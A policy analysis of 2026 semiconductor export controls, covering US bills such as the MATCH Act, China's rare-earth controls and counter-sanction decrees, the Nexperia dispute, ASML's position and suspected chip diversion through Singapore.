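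Congress has been moving towards a ban on advanced AI chip sales to China. The original version of the AI Overwatch Act would have given Congress 30 days to block certain export licences (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. Later drafts would forbid sales of the most advanced chips to China, along with remote access to them. Lau and colleagues describe the ban as permanent, while Bloomberg's Eastland reports that it would last at least 18 months. It would cover chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200.

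To address diversion, the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad or to monitor the exporter's stock. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia has since announced that it will require some foreign cloud companies to use software that can show the US government where its chips are.

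Both bills gained support in November 2026 after a scandal involving Huang and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under investigation over restricted chips. By December 4, Eastland reported, congressional leaders and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to include both in the annual defence bill, together with the MATCH Act on equipment. Both chambers still had to pass the package, and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, and Trump has repeatedly said he does not want China to have Blackwell chips. A year earlier, however, Nvidia's lobbying and White House support had helped remove a similar measure from that year's defence bill.

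### Delay, location and common limits

Governments that control tools and chips may want to delay a rival, influence where companies build AI, or enforce safety limits that apply to everyone. These aims need different controls, and a measure that serves one can work against another.

Equipment controls are best suited to delaying a rival, because they limit how many chips it can make until it has its own machines. But their effect on AI models may be modest. In the simple model above, increasing Nvidia's advantage over Huawei from 25-fold to 100-fold adds only three to seven months to the lag. Achieving even this delay requires a government to restrict chip sales, smuggling and remote access as well, because a rival that can import or rent chips does not depend on its own factories. The delay is most useful to a government that has a plan for it, such as improving its defences against AI-assisted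 cyberattacks.

Controlling chipmaking tools is much less useful for steering where companies build AI. Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips, yet the United States has 72 per cent of the compute, so where chips are made has little influence on where data centres are built. Licences for finished chips work better, because a government can approve a sale to one country and refuse it to another. Barnett suggests selling small buyers access to large data centres instead of chips, which would spread the use of AI while keeping the hardware in a few places. Countries that want their own AI industry may not accept renting access from someone else.

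Common safety limits, unlike the other two aims, need a rival's cooperation. A narrow supply chain helps because inspectors would have few factories to watch, and the tracking that the Chip Security Act requires could later help verify an agreement. A government could also offer access to tools and chips in return for inspections, until the rival can make its own. That offer would be harder to make under the AI Overwatch Act, because a president could not license the most advanced chips to China while the ban lasted.

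## What can China withhold or punish in return?

China has no EUV machines to withhold, but it refines most of the world's rare earths, buys more than a third of all chipmaking tools, and has authority over foreign companies' factories and staff on its territory. Its government has used all three against countries that restrict its industries. Of the three, the mineral controls come closest to meeting all four conditions for a usable chokepoint.

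### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

Refiners recover the metals gallium and germanium mostly as by-products of processing aluminium and zinc ores. China produces about 98 per cent of the world's raw gallium and about 60 per cent of its refined germanium. The 17 rare earths are not especially scarce, but separating them takes specialised plants, most of which are in China. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) puts China's share of rare-earth refining above 90 per cent, while Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026) puts it at about 70 per cent.

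China's Commerce Ministry tightened exports of these materials in four main steps.

| Start | Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium exports to any country | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and a separate ban on sales to the US military | General ban suspended until January 27, 2027; military ban in force |
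| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium | In force |
| October 2025 | Controls on five more rare earths, processing technology and some foreign-made goods | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

The 2023 licences followed new Dutch limits on immersion DUV machines within days, and the 2024 ban came a day after the United States extended its rules to more foreign-made tools. According to Geopolitechs' *China export controlled more fentanyl precursor to enforce the Kuala Lumpur Deal*, officials would in principle refuse all export licences for the United States under the 2024 ban, which also applied to anyone in a third country who passed Chinese material on to American buyers.

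The October 2025 measures went much further. They would have covered magnets and some other goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value, compared with the usual American threshold of 25 per cent. Officials would also have reviewed case by case any sale of the listed rare earths for making logic chips at 14 nm or finer, or for the tools that make them.

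In November 2025 the ministry suspended the October measures for a year under the truce between Trump and Xi. On November 9, 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, the ministry extended it by two months. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a research organisation, pointed out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the suspensions leave the general licensing system in place.

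Toolmakers and fabs use these materials in small amounts, but for demanding jobs:

- **Dysprosium and terbium** help magnets keep their strength when hot. Strong magnets drive the motors that position wafers and some of the pumps that maintain a vacuum.
- **Yttrium** goes into the ceramic coatings that protect the inside of etching chambers from plasma.
- **Germanium** forms part of the transistors in advanced chips, which fabs deposit from a gas. It also suits optics for carbon dioxide lasers, the type in EUV light sources.
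- **Gallium** goes into power chips and lasers rather than ordinary silicon processors, so it matters more for a data centre's power supplies than for its AI chips.
- **Superhard materials**, mainly synthetic diamond, cut and polish wafers.

### What the mineral controls did to prices and supply

Carmakers, which buy magnets in bulk, suffered the clearest damage. In May 2025, the month after the rare-earth licences began, China's magnet exports were about 74 per cent lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week. The European price of dysprosium roughly tripled within weeks. Yttrium oxide rose from less than $10 a kilogram in Europe at the start of 2025 to more than $100 that November. Prices inside China rose far less, so the licences probably caused most of the increase in Europe.

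The price of germanium roughly doubled between mid-2023 and the end of 2024. But the US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on both gallium and germanium would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 per cent of GDP. American imports of antimony compounds from Thailand and Mexico jumped after December 2024, which suggests that buyers were getting around China's ban by importing Chinese material through third countries.

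Magnet exports recovered during the summer of 2025, but the truce that November did not end the supply problems. The Star's *China moves to secure critical mineral supply chain with sweeping new framework* (2026) reported that after Trump visited China in May 2026, the White House said China would address American concerns about rare earth shortages. A licensing office can slow deliveries without refusing anyone, which makes the effect of the delays hard to measure.

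There is less evidence of damage to chipmaking. A toolmaker can store enough yttrium or dysprosium for many machines, so it can go without new supplies for longer than a car factory can.

China has few rivals in these materials, a ministry that can enforce its rules at the border, and little export income to lose. The fourth condition, substitution time, is the most likely to change. In July 2025 the US Defense Department guaranteed the American mining company MP Materials a minimum price for ten years to support a magnet factory due to open in 2028. The United States is also backing a plant in Western Australia that should produce 100 tonnes of gallium a year, more than a tenth of world output. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Combs (2025) said that China's controls were already changing the logic of investment in mining and refining.

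In June 2026 China banned exports of goods with military uses to ten American entities, including MP Materials and its competitor USA Rare Earth. Analysts considered the ban mostly symbolic, according to Izvestia.kiev.ua's *Китай запровадив суворі експортні обмеження проти найбільших американських компаній*. The ban could still make it harder for the two companies to get Chinese equipment and materials for the plants meant to replace Chinese supply.

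### How much do toolmakers need their Chinese customers?

China can also refuse to buy. The table gives the share of each company's revenue that came from China in its financial year ending in 2025.

| Company | Year to | Share of revenue from China |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | October 2025 | about 30% |
| Lam Research | June 2025 | about 34% |
| Tokyo Electron | March 2025 | about 40% |

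China's share of equipment makers' revenue may have fallen in 2026, as memory makers and Taiwanese fabs bought more. The Hindustan Times reported in December 2026 that Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron still got a larger share of their revenue from China than ASML, which got 19 per cent there in the first nine months of the year.

These sales help toolmakers spread the cost of their research. Applied had revenue of about $28.4 billion in its 2025 financial year, including about $8.5 billion from China, and spent about $3.6 billion on research. At the company's average gross margin of 49 per cent, its Chinese sales left roughly $4.2 billion after the cost of making the products, more than it spent on research. Without those sales, Applied could still have paid for its research, but its operating profit would have fallen by about half.

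The Chinese market does poorly on the four-condition test as a way to pressure a foreign government. The Chinese state can tell fabs what to buy, as its domestic purchase rule shows. But a boycott of American etchers would hurt SMIC and CXMT before it hurt Applied, and in 2026 fabs elsewhere would probably buy many of the machines China refused. The Chinese market probably affects policy mainly through toolmakers that lobby their own governments to keep it open.

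China has tried boycotts of other products. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's chips, and the United States tightened its chip controls five months later. In June 2026 it excluded 46 American companies from government purchasing. That August the Commerce Ministry opened its first national security investigation of imports, which covers office printers and copiers that run foreign software. Xinhua's *China rolls out countermeasures against U.S. restrictive measures* (2026) reports that the investigators will consider whether domestic manufacturers can meet demand. If they applied that test to chipmaking tools, foreign etchers would be easier to exclude than foreign lithography machines.

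### The 2026 decrees

On November 30, 2026, three US government departments warned American companies about six decrees that China's State Council, or cabinet, had issued that year. The two most important for toolmakers, Decrees 834 and 835, date from April. *China’s New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026), a note from the American law firm Debevoise, describes how they work.

Decree 835 lets China's Ministry of Justice declare that a foreign country is unlawfully applying a law or conducting an investigation outside its own territory. After that, no organisation or individual may carry out the measure or help others to. Chinese people and companies can sue anyone who does, and officials can put foreign offenders on a "Malicious Entity List". Officials can then freeze the offenders' assets, refuse them visas or forbid Chinese companies to deal with them. These penalties can extend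 to any company that an offender actually controls, whereas the suspended American affiliates rule depends on 50 per cent ownership.

Decree 834 lets officials investigate foreign companies that interrupt normal business with Chinese partners or damage China's supply chains. Debevoise thinks this could cover a company that refuses to sell to a Chinese customer because of foreign export controls. Officials can then restrict the company's trade and bar its staff from China. People in China who disobey these countermeasures may be unable to leave the country.

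The other four decrees concern outbound investment and technology, minerals, travel, and chip designs. In a national emergency, Decree 842 lets the state license a protected foreign chip design without the owner's consent (Stan, *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry rejected the American warning about the decrees the next day (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Warn China Decrees Raise Legal Risks for American Firms*, 2026).

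A court case under an older law shows how these rules can affect a company outside China. In October 2022 the Singapore shipping company Ocean Network Express agreed to carry surveillance equipment to Panama for the Hong Kong subsidiary of Hikvision, a Chinese manufacturer on the US Entity List. When the cargo arrived, the carrier asked who would receive it, and the subsidiary said only that some was going to Venezuela and Nicaragua. The carrier sent everything back to Shanghai, citing the risk of breaking US rules.

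The subsidiary sued in the Shanghai Maritime Court and won the full value of the cargo plus interest. Morrison Foerster's *China's Court Takes Expansive View in Applying the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2026) reports that both parties to the contract came from outside mainland China and had chosen Singapore law. The court held that China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law applied anyway. In June 2026 the Supreme People's Court published the ruling, which makes it an important reference for other courts.

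An American toolmaker with a contract to maintain etching machines at a Chinese fab could face a harder choice if BIS ordered it to stop. If it continued, it would risk a heavy fine and an export ban, as Applied did over SMIC. If it stopped, the fab could sue it in China, where a court can seize money that Chinese customers owe it. Its Chinese subsidiary could ask for a waiver under Decree 835, but Debevoise is unsure whether officials will grant many.

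The toolmaker would almost certainly obey BIS, because an export ban would cost it far more than a lawsuit in China. The decrees therefore can't keep machines and spare parts flowing to SMIC. They may have more effect on companies that do more than American law requires. Casares-Lauritsen, in *Where Counter-Sanctions Liability Actually Lives*, argues that these companies face the greatest risk of civil damages if China can reach their assets or staff. The shipping case fits this, since Hikvision's place on the Entity List restricted sales to the company but did not by itself forbid anyone to carry its products. American controls benefit when companies are this cautious, for example when a toolmaker's Singapore subsidiary turns down a legal sale to avoid trouble, and Chinese lawsuits make such caution more expensive.

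So far China has used the new powers sparingly. The Ministry of Justice has applied Decree 835 twice, both times to stop people from helping European Union investigations into Chinese companies. CMS's *State Council Decree 835 countering unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction measures in practice* links both decisions to European requests for information held in China. In May 2026 the Commerce Ministry used older rules to forbid compliance with American sanctions on five Chinese companies over Iranian oil, according to CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox*. None of these decisions concerned chipmaking tools. China has reason for restraint because it still wants foreign investment, and every penalty makes companies less willing to invest.

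### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple chips, such as the diodes and transistors that switch and regulate current in cars. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2019. The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, and the affiliates rule of September 2025 would have extended those restrictions to Nexperia as a subsidiary.

That same month, the Dutch government gave itself the power to block Nexperia's decisions, citing serious failings in how the company was run and a risk that crucial technology would leave Europe. Cybernews' *Nexperia takes Wingtech and founder to court over alleged $2B damages* reports that Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, had a conflict of interest and had tried to dismiss three important board members who were not Chinese. An Amsterdam court then removed Zhang from management and took away most of Wingtech's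 voting rights.

Within days China banned exports of Nexperia chips from Dongguan, in southern China, where the company packages about 70 per cent of its output. Other manufacturers make similar chips, but a carmaker has to test and approve a replacement before using it, which can take months. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada. In November 2025 Honda expected the shortage to cost it ¥150 billion, or about $1 billion.

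After the meeting between Trump and Xi, China began to allow exports for civilian use, and the Dutch government suspended its order later in November 2025. China's ban had led the government to back down, but it could not make the Dutch court lift its measures, so Wingtech did not get its company back.

The shortages have eased, but the Dutch and Chinese sides of Nexperia have split. The Dutch headquarters accuses the Chinese side of building a separate, competing supply chain. According to ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda de 2.000 millones* (2026), court-appointed managers have proposed that Wingtech keep the Chinese operations while outside investors take a majority stake in the rest. Wingtech rejects this plan as expropriation.

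Both sides are now using their own courts:

- **In China:** Wingtech sued Nexperia entities and managers in May 2026 for 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion). A court froze assets worth 2.14 billion yuan in August, and on November 2 another order barred several managers and Nexperia companies from selling shares or intellectual property.
- **In the Netherlands:** Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese subsidiaries. In November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims, with penalties of up to €300 million.

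Wingtech says the Amsterdam order has no force in China and warns that anyone who helps breach the Chinese orders could be liable there, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*. A manager may therefore be unable to obey both courts.

China could ban chip exports on a larger scale than it did with Nexperia. The Hindustan Times reports that China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which are common in electronics and cars. AI data centres also need simple chips, so a wider ban could delay new data centres. But it would cost Chinese factories far more sales than the Nexperia ban did, and give every foreign buyer a reason to find other suppliers.

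### What other governments gave up

China's restrictions on rare-earth exports have produced the clearest changes in American policy. In May 2025, while magnets were scarce, the United States told the main suppliers of chip design software to stop selling to China. It lifted that restriction in July, after China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports. In November it suspended the affiliates rule and dropped an additional 100 per cent tariff that was about to take effect. Both governments were trading several concessions at once, so it is impossible to say how much the rare-earth restrictions achieved by themselves.

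The measures Washington gave up were only weeks old or had not yet begun, and officials could withdraw them without asking Congress. The United States has kept the main equipment rules of 2022 to 2024 and continued to add controls during the truce, including the letters about Hua Hong in April 2026 and the rule on remote access that November. China's rare earths have therefore helped to stop or delay some new restrictions but have not reversed the ones that limit SMIC.

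The earlier controls on gallium and germanium changed no American or Dutch decision on chips. They affected fewer companies, and traders could send some material through other countries. The boycotts and decrees have so far raised costs for foreign companies, but there is no clear sign that they made a government change its policy.

The MATCH Act would test whether China's leverage works on Congress as well as on the president. Sputnik's *China Will Take Measures to Protect Companies Amid US Export Control Measures* (2026) reported that when a House committee approved the bill in April 2026, China's Commerce Ministry promised "firm and necessary measures" if it became law. A president can suspend a BIS rule during trade talks, but he needs authority from Congress to suspend a law. China's suspensions of its mineral controls end on January 10 and January 27, so if Congress passes the bill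 in December, China will have to decide within weeks whether to let the controls return.

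## Why are the Netherlands and ASML resisting the MATCH Act?

If Congress passes the MATCH Act, American officials will have to impose their own controls on Dutch and Japanese chipmaking tools unless the two governments match their export rules to American ones. Both governments already limit sales of their best tools to China, partly because the United States pressed them to. The Dutch government opposes the Act because it would lose the right to decide on the remaining sales to China, which make up about a fifth of ASML's revenue.

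### How The Hague and Tokyo came to restrict exports

In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+. The government needed no new law, because EUV machines already required a Dutch export licence. The refusal probably cost ASML little at first, since chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea wanted the EUV machines it could build.

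The next restrictions took longer to negotiate. From October 2022 American toolmakers had to turn down Chinese orders that ASML and Tokyo Electron could still accept, and the Biden administration pressed the Netherlands and Japan to close the gap. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. That July Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking tool, and in September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's most capable immersion DUV machines and some deposition tools. Neither government named China in its rules, and officials in both countries assess each licence application individually.

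In return, The Hague and Tokyo kept control of their own licensing. In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over sales of two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, to advanced Chinese fabs. The Dutch government brought those models under its own rules in September 2024, so that ASML would apply to The Hague for permission. Three months later BIS exempted the Netherlands and Japan from its new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking tools.

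The Dutch and Japanese governments exposed their industries to retaliation, such as China's export licence requirements for gallium and germanium, but the commercial losses were modest. Chinese fabs bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+, and China remained a large market for Tokyo Electron. The sponsors of the MATCH Act want to stop most of these sales.

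### What the bills would require

The original House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), dates from April 2. Its companion of April 13, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), follows the same steps:

1. Within 60 days, American officials list the tools and Chinese fabs to control.
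2. Diplomats ask the allied governments whose companies make such tools to adopt the same controls.
3. After 150 days, officials tell Congress which governments have done so. They can extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps.
4. The Commerce Department applies American controls to tools from the countries that have not complied.

The bills combine two kinds of control. Countrywide controls would stop sales of certain tools to anyone in China, except to existing foreign-owned fabs such as TSMC's. In the Senate bill, these tools include every immersion DUV machine and the equipment that makes the vertical connections in stacked memory chips.

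The other controls would stop allied companies from selling almost anything to particular Chinese companies. The Senate bill lists SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and all Chinese toolmakers, along with firms that have joint ventures or research agreements with them. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports that lawmakers want to cover whole companies because a chipmaker could otherwise buy machines for an older fab and later move them to an advanced one.

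American officials could claim jurisdiction over a foreign tool because it contains any controlled American part or a chip made with American tools. They could also restrict how toolmakers use American parts in their tools, which would avoid some of the argument about jurisdiction. This is a serious threat to ASML because it has a factory in San Diego.

On April 22, the House Foreign Affairs Committee considered a narrower version of the bill, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It gives allies 240 days and drops the automatic refusal of servicing licences. It also no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong, so Hua Hong could keep buying many tools for its older fabs. The committee approved the bill 36 to 8, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports it. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled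 Back Under Pressure* reported that the narrower bill kept a countrywide restriction on ASML's immersion DUV machines.

| Version | Time for allies | Possible extension | Servicing at targeted fabs | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, April 2 | 150 days | 90 days | Licence needed, with a policy of refusal | After 5 years |
| Senate bill, April 13 | 150 days | 90 days | Licence needed, with a policy of refusal | No date |
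| House committee text, April 22 | 240 days | 60 days | Licence needed | After 5 years |
| Defence bill, early December | Reportedly eight months | Unpublished | US permission needed | Unpublished |

The eight months in the last row come from the Hindustan Times. They match both the committee's 240 days and the Senate's 150 days plus the full extension.

Supporters have tried to pass the Act as part of the annual defence bill since the summer. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that senators planned to add it to their version of the bill, along with the AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts. American Compass describes the Senate's text as stronger than the House committee's. On November 12, three House committee chairmen called on Congress to pass the Act as part of the defence bill.

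Eastland reported that by December 3 the sponsors needed the approval of only one more lawmaker, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. By then negotiators had softened the servicing rule but had otherwise changed the three bills very little. In early December neither chamber had voted on the final package, and congressional leaders had not published its text.

The 2026 defence bill has divided the parties more than usual. In July the House passed its version by only 216 votes to 212, a week after Senate Democrats blocked a version over the war with Iran, according to WKNO's *House passes Pentagon funding and limits on stock trades* (2026). If the president signed the package on December 15, a 240-day deadline would fall in mid-August 2027.

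Chinese fabs could use those months to buy more machines. At the rate estimated for 2025, they would get about 60 NXT:1980i machines in eight months. The April bills and the committee text require officials to explain how they are preventing stockpiling, but only if they extend the deadline.

### The case for closing the gap

FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, endorsed the Act as a way to strengthen controls and align them with those of allies. It calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain." ASML makes most of the immersion machines that SMIC needs, and China has no proven replacement.

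That argument is strongest for China's future capacity. Chinese fabs have about 340 immersion machines, and SMIC's advanced lines probably need only a tenth of them. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. A ban on new sales would therefore take years to reduce AI chip output, unless machines already in China began to fail.

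The bill's lesser-known restrictions on tools that make vertical connections between memory chips could limit Huawei's output sooner than the lithography restrictions, because Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory. However, China might already have stocks of those tools too.

The sponsors also want equal treatment for American companies. They complain in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that American rules are stricter than those of close allies and that China uses front companies to get around controls on named firms. The House committee text adds that officials should not impose controls or licensing policies on American companies unless allied governments match them in practice. This gives Applied Materials and Lam Research a reason to support the bill's approach to allies, even though they would lose Chinese customers.

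John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, also fears a strong Chinese competitor, but he thinks further restrictions would create one sooner. They disagree partly about what would happen in Chinese fabs if ASML left. Fabs that can still buy and maintain ASML's machines have little commercial reason to choose untested local ones.

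### How much ASML could lose

China's share of ASML's sales is falling quickly, but mainly because ASML is selling more elsewhere. The amounts in the table are estimates based on ASML's sales and its forecast for 2026.

| Year | Total sales | China's share | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | €28.3 billion | 36.1% | €10.2 billion |
| 2025 | €32.7 billion | 29.1% | €9.5 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | €44–45 billion | about 20% | about €8.9 billion |

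IO+ puts China's share of ASML's 2025 sales at 33 per cent, a figure that probably excludes servicing. Bakolia reports in *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* that China accounted for 23 per cent of ASML's €8.4 billion in machine sales in the third quarter of 2026.

Estimates of the Act's cost to ASML differ because they measure different losses. ASML's annual revenue from servicing machines in China is usually put at $1–1.5 billion, or 2–3 per cent of its expected sales in 2026. IO+ reports that Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, warned that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14–15 per cent and operating income by 16–17 per cent. That revenue loss is far larger than the servicing revenue and would equal about 70 to 75 per cent of ASML's expected sales in China in 2026, so Dassen was probably including machines that Chinese customers would stop buying.

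ASML might replace some of this revenue at first. As long as it has more orders than it can fill, another customer could take a Chinese fab's place in the queue. But ASML sells China many older immersion models, which leading chipmakers elsewhere may not want. The loss would also grow if demand for AI chips weakened.

The Hindustan Times points to harm beyond ASML. China could not expand its large output of 28 nm chips without new DUV machines. Its output of older memory chips would also grow less, at a time when buyers expect Chinese factories to bring down high prices.

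### The objection to American authority

The Dutch government says it shares the American concern about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology. On June 15 Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament that the government preferred to judge each licence application rather than refuse almost all of them for certain countries, as Zhang reported in the Epoch Times. The government formally rejected the Act in November and called its reach outside the United States unacceptable. Sjoerdsma later said more bluntly that "the US is not the boss of Veldhoven," ASML's home town.

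A case-by-case policy lets The Hague approve a machine for a car-chip fab and refuse one for SMIC. It also lets the government adjust its decisions to relations with China, which the bill's sponsors distrust. A Chinese group can buy a machine for a permitted fab and use it elsewhere, and Dutch officials have limited ways to check. The sovereignty argument does not resolve this problem. Inspections might, but China would have to admit the inspectors.

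European critics of the bill also complain that the Trump administration asked allies for restraint while it let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. The complaint has weakened since early 2026 because Nvidia has stopped those shipments. But even the AI Overwatch Act would let American officials license Nvidia's older H200, while the MATCH Act would deny Dutch officials similar discretion over a lithography machine that dates from the mid-2010s.

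ASML could also face penalties under China's 2026 decrees if it obeyed an American order. The company warned in its 2025 annual report that countermeasures by affected countries could leave it with conflicting legal duties.

### Would ending servicing backfire?

IO+ reports that yields at Chinese fabs would decline within 12 to 18 months if a servicing ban ended ASML's maintenance, but it gives no test or source for that estimate. VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”* reports that advanced fabs are especially vulnerable because the extra exposures of multiple patterning wear the machines faster, and the machines need regular maintenance to stay precise. CXMT is also exposed because it used multiple patterning when it began mass production of its fifth generation of DRAM in September 2026.

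Poor maintenance could lower SMIC's yields by letting its machines drift. If this doubled its estimated defect density from 0.14 to 0.28 per square centimetre, the yield formula implies that the yield of a 400-square-millimetre Ascend 950 processor would fall from 57 to 33 per cent. SMIC would get 43 per cent fewer good processors from each wafer, but it could make up the difference by processing more wafers, since lithography machines are not what limits its output. Huawei would pay more for each chip but might still receive as many.

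China could also keep its best lines running by taking parts from other machines. If it lost a fifth of its working immersion machines every year, the number would fall from 340 to about 110 after five years, still more than three times what SMIC's advanced lines probably need. This assumes that parts are interchangeable and that the government puts SMIC first. Fabs making older chips would then suffer most, although the Act's main purpose is to limit AI.

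Opponents of a ban argue that it would also help China build its own machines. @lithos_graphein, the pseudonymous engineer, told the Hindustan Times that ASML's machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, the Chinese lithography company. Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. A Chinese fab can already dismantle a machine it owns, but it risks losing ASML's support if it does. That risk would disappear if ASML left.

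These gains would be real but slow. Engineers who take apart a lens can measure its shape without learning how Zeiss polished it. Aishengna aims to build 20 machines in 2027, and at that rate it would need 17 years to replace the 340 in Chinese fabs. It also relies on Japanese parts. The April Senate bill and the House committee text both target Chinese toolmakers' factories, so Japan would have to stop supplying those parts or face American action. Enforcing those rules could slow Aishengna more than ASML's former staff could help it.

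Over a few years, losing ASML's service would probably hurt China's chipmakers more than it would help the country's toolmakers. The risk that cutting off service backfires grows with time, because fabs would have to rely on local engineers and suppliers and could not easily go back. ASML would also lose what its staff learn inside Chinese fabs, and Washington would have no service left to withdraw.

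The softer rule in the defence bill avoids part of this problem. If ASML needs permission from US officials for repairs, they can allow them at a fab making 40 nm chips, refuse them at one making 7 nm chips, and threaten to refuse more. The outcome would depend on how strictly BIS handled applications and whether SMIC trusted the arrangement enough to delay its plans to replace ASML.

### What bargaining power the allies have shown

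Allied governments and toolmakers seem to have won some changes. The House committee added 90 days to the original deadline, and negotiators later turned a ban on servicing into a licence requirement. Eastland calls the servicing change a small win for equipment makers. These include American firms with their own lobbyists, so the Dutch government was not solely responsible for it. The restriction that matters most to ASML, on immersion DUV, remained in the House committee's reduced bill.

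The Dutch government has continued to campaign against the Act. Prime Minister Rob Jetten and Sjoerdsma raised it in Washington, and the European Commission joined the Dutch in calling on Congress to drop it. On November 25, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing that he aimed to stop the bill from passing. China and the Netherlands agreed that day to keep talking about export controls, although their joint declaration did not mention the Act.

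Sjoerdsma has also said that if the bill passes, he will ask the Trump administration not to enforce it. Whether that could work depends on the final text. The House committee's version requires the Commerce Department to act unless officials certify that every allied supplier has adopted the controls. The April Senate bill requires it to act only after officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would materially harm national security. An administration that never made this certification would miss a legal deadline, but it would not trigger the controls.

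The Netherlands has little to threaten the United States with, even though its government has legal power over ASML, which has the strongest monopoly in the industry. ASML sells mostly to customers in Asia and the United States, and very little in Europe. If The Hague held back EUV machines from Intel, TSMC or Samsung, it would hurt ASML's business with its largest customers and the supply of chips to European companies. The Netherlands also relies on the United States, its ally, for military protection. ASML needs its American factories and suppliers, so Washington could halt its production too.

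Washington's dependence on the Dutch is clearer in enforcement. American officials can't inspect a warehouse in Veldhoven without Dutch consent and would need Dutch customs data to trace spare parts. If they imposed controls over the Dutch government's objections, they would have to rely on ASML's fear of penalties. ASML would also have a stronger reason to remove American parts from its DUV machines. Sjoerdsma has said that the Netherlands and the EU would consider joint responses, including countermeasures.

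CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names Japan's Nikon and Canon, along with ASML, among the bill's main targets. Neither dominates lithography as ASML does, but Japanese companies dominate resist coating machines and EUV photoresist, and they make parts that Aishengna cannot yet replace. Japan could therefore do as much as the Netherlands to slow a Chinese lithography industry. Tokyo Electron's large Chinese sales give the Japanese government a similar reason to resist the Act, but Japan depends on the United States for its defence against China. Public opposition to the Act has come mainly from The Hague and Brussels.

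## How are Singapore and its neighbours squeezed between the United States and China?

Nvidia has reported that Singapore accounts for 22 per cent of its revenue, yet companies in Singapore use only about 1 per cent of its chips, according to 2025 figures in The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. The gap made many people suspect that Chinese companies were getting restricted chips through Singapore. In January 2025 American lawmakers singled out Singapore in a letter urging the White House to impose strict licensing on countries that would not crack down on shipments to China, according to AsiaOne's *Alleged fraud involving Nvidia chips*. In November 2026 the US government began requiring licences for AI chips going to Singapore and four other countries.

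### Invoices, shipments and diversion

The 22 per cent figure reflects where Nvidia sends its bills. For example, a company might buy chips through an office in Singapore for a data centre in Japan. Nvidia invoices the Singapore office, and a factory in Taiwan ships the chips to Japan. The sale counts as revenue from Singapore, although the chips never entered the country.

Nvidia says its customers use Singapore to centralise invoicing and that shipments to the country made up less than 2 per cent of its revenue in its 2025 financial year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore police bust major ring smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China-based DeepSeek*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has said that the vast majority of the chips never enter Singapore.

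Transshipment means sending goods through a third country, or only invoicing them there, on the way to their destination. It is legal and ordinary in a trading hub. Diversion means the goods end up with a user or in a country for which nobody had a licence. A diverted server might pass through a warehouse in Singapore or only have a Singaporean invoice, so nobody can tell from sales figures alone how much diversion takes place.

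Even the small share of chips that reaches Singapore could still be a concern. Two per cent of Nvidia's revenue that year was about $2.6 billion, enough to buy roughly 100,000 chips at an assumed price of $25,000 each.

### The server fraud case

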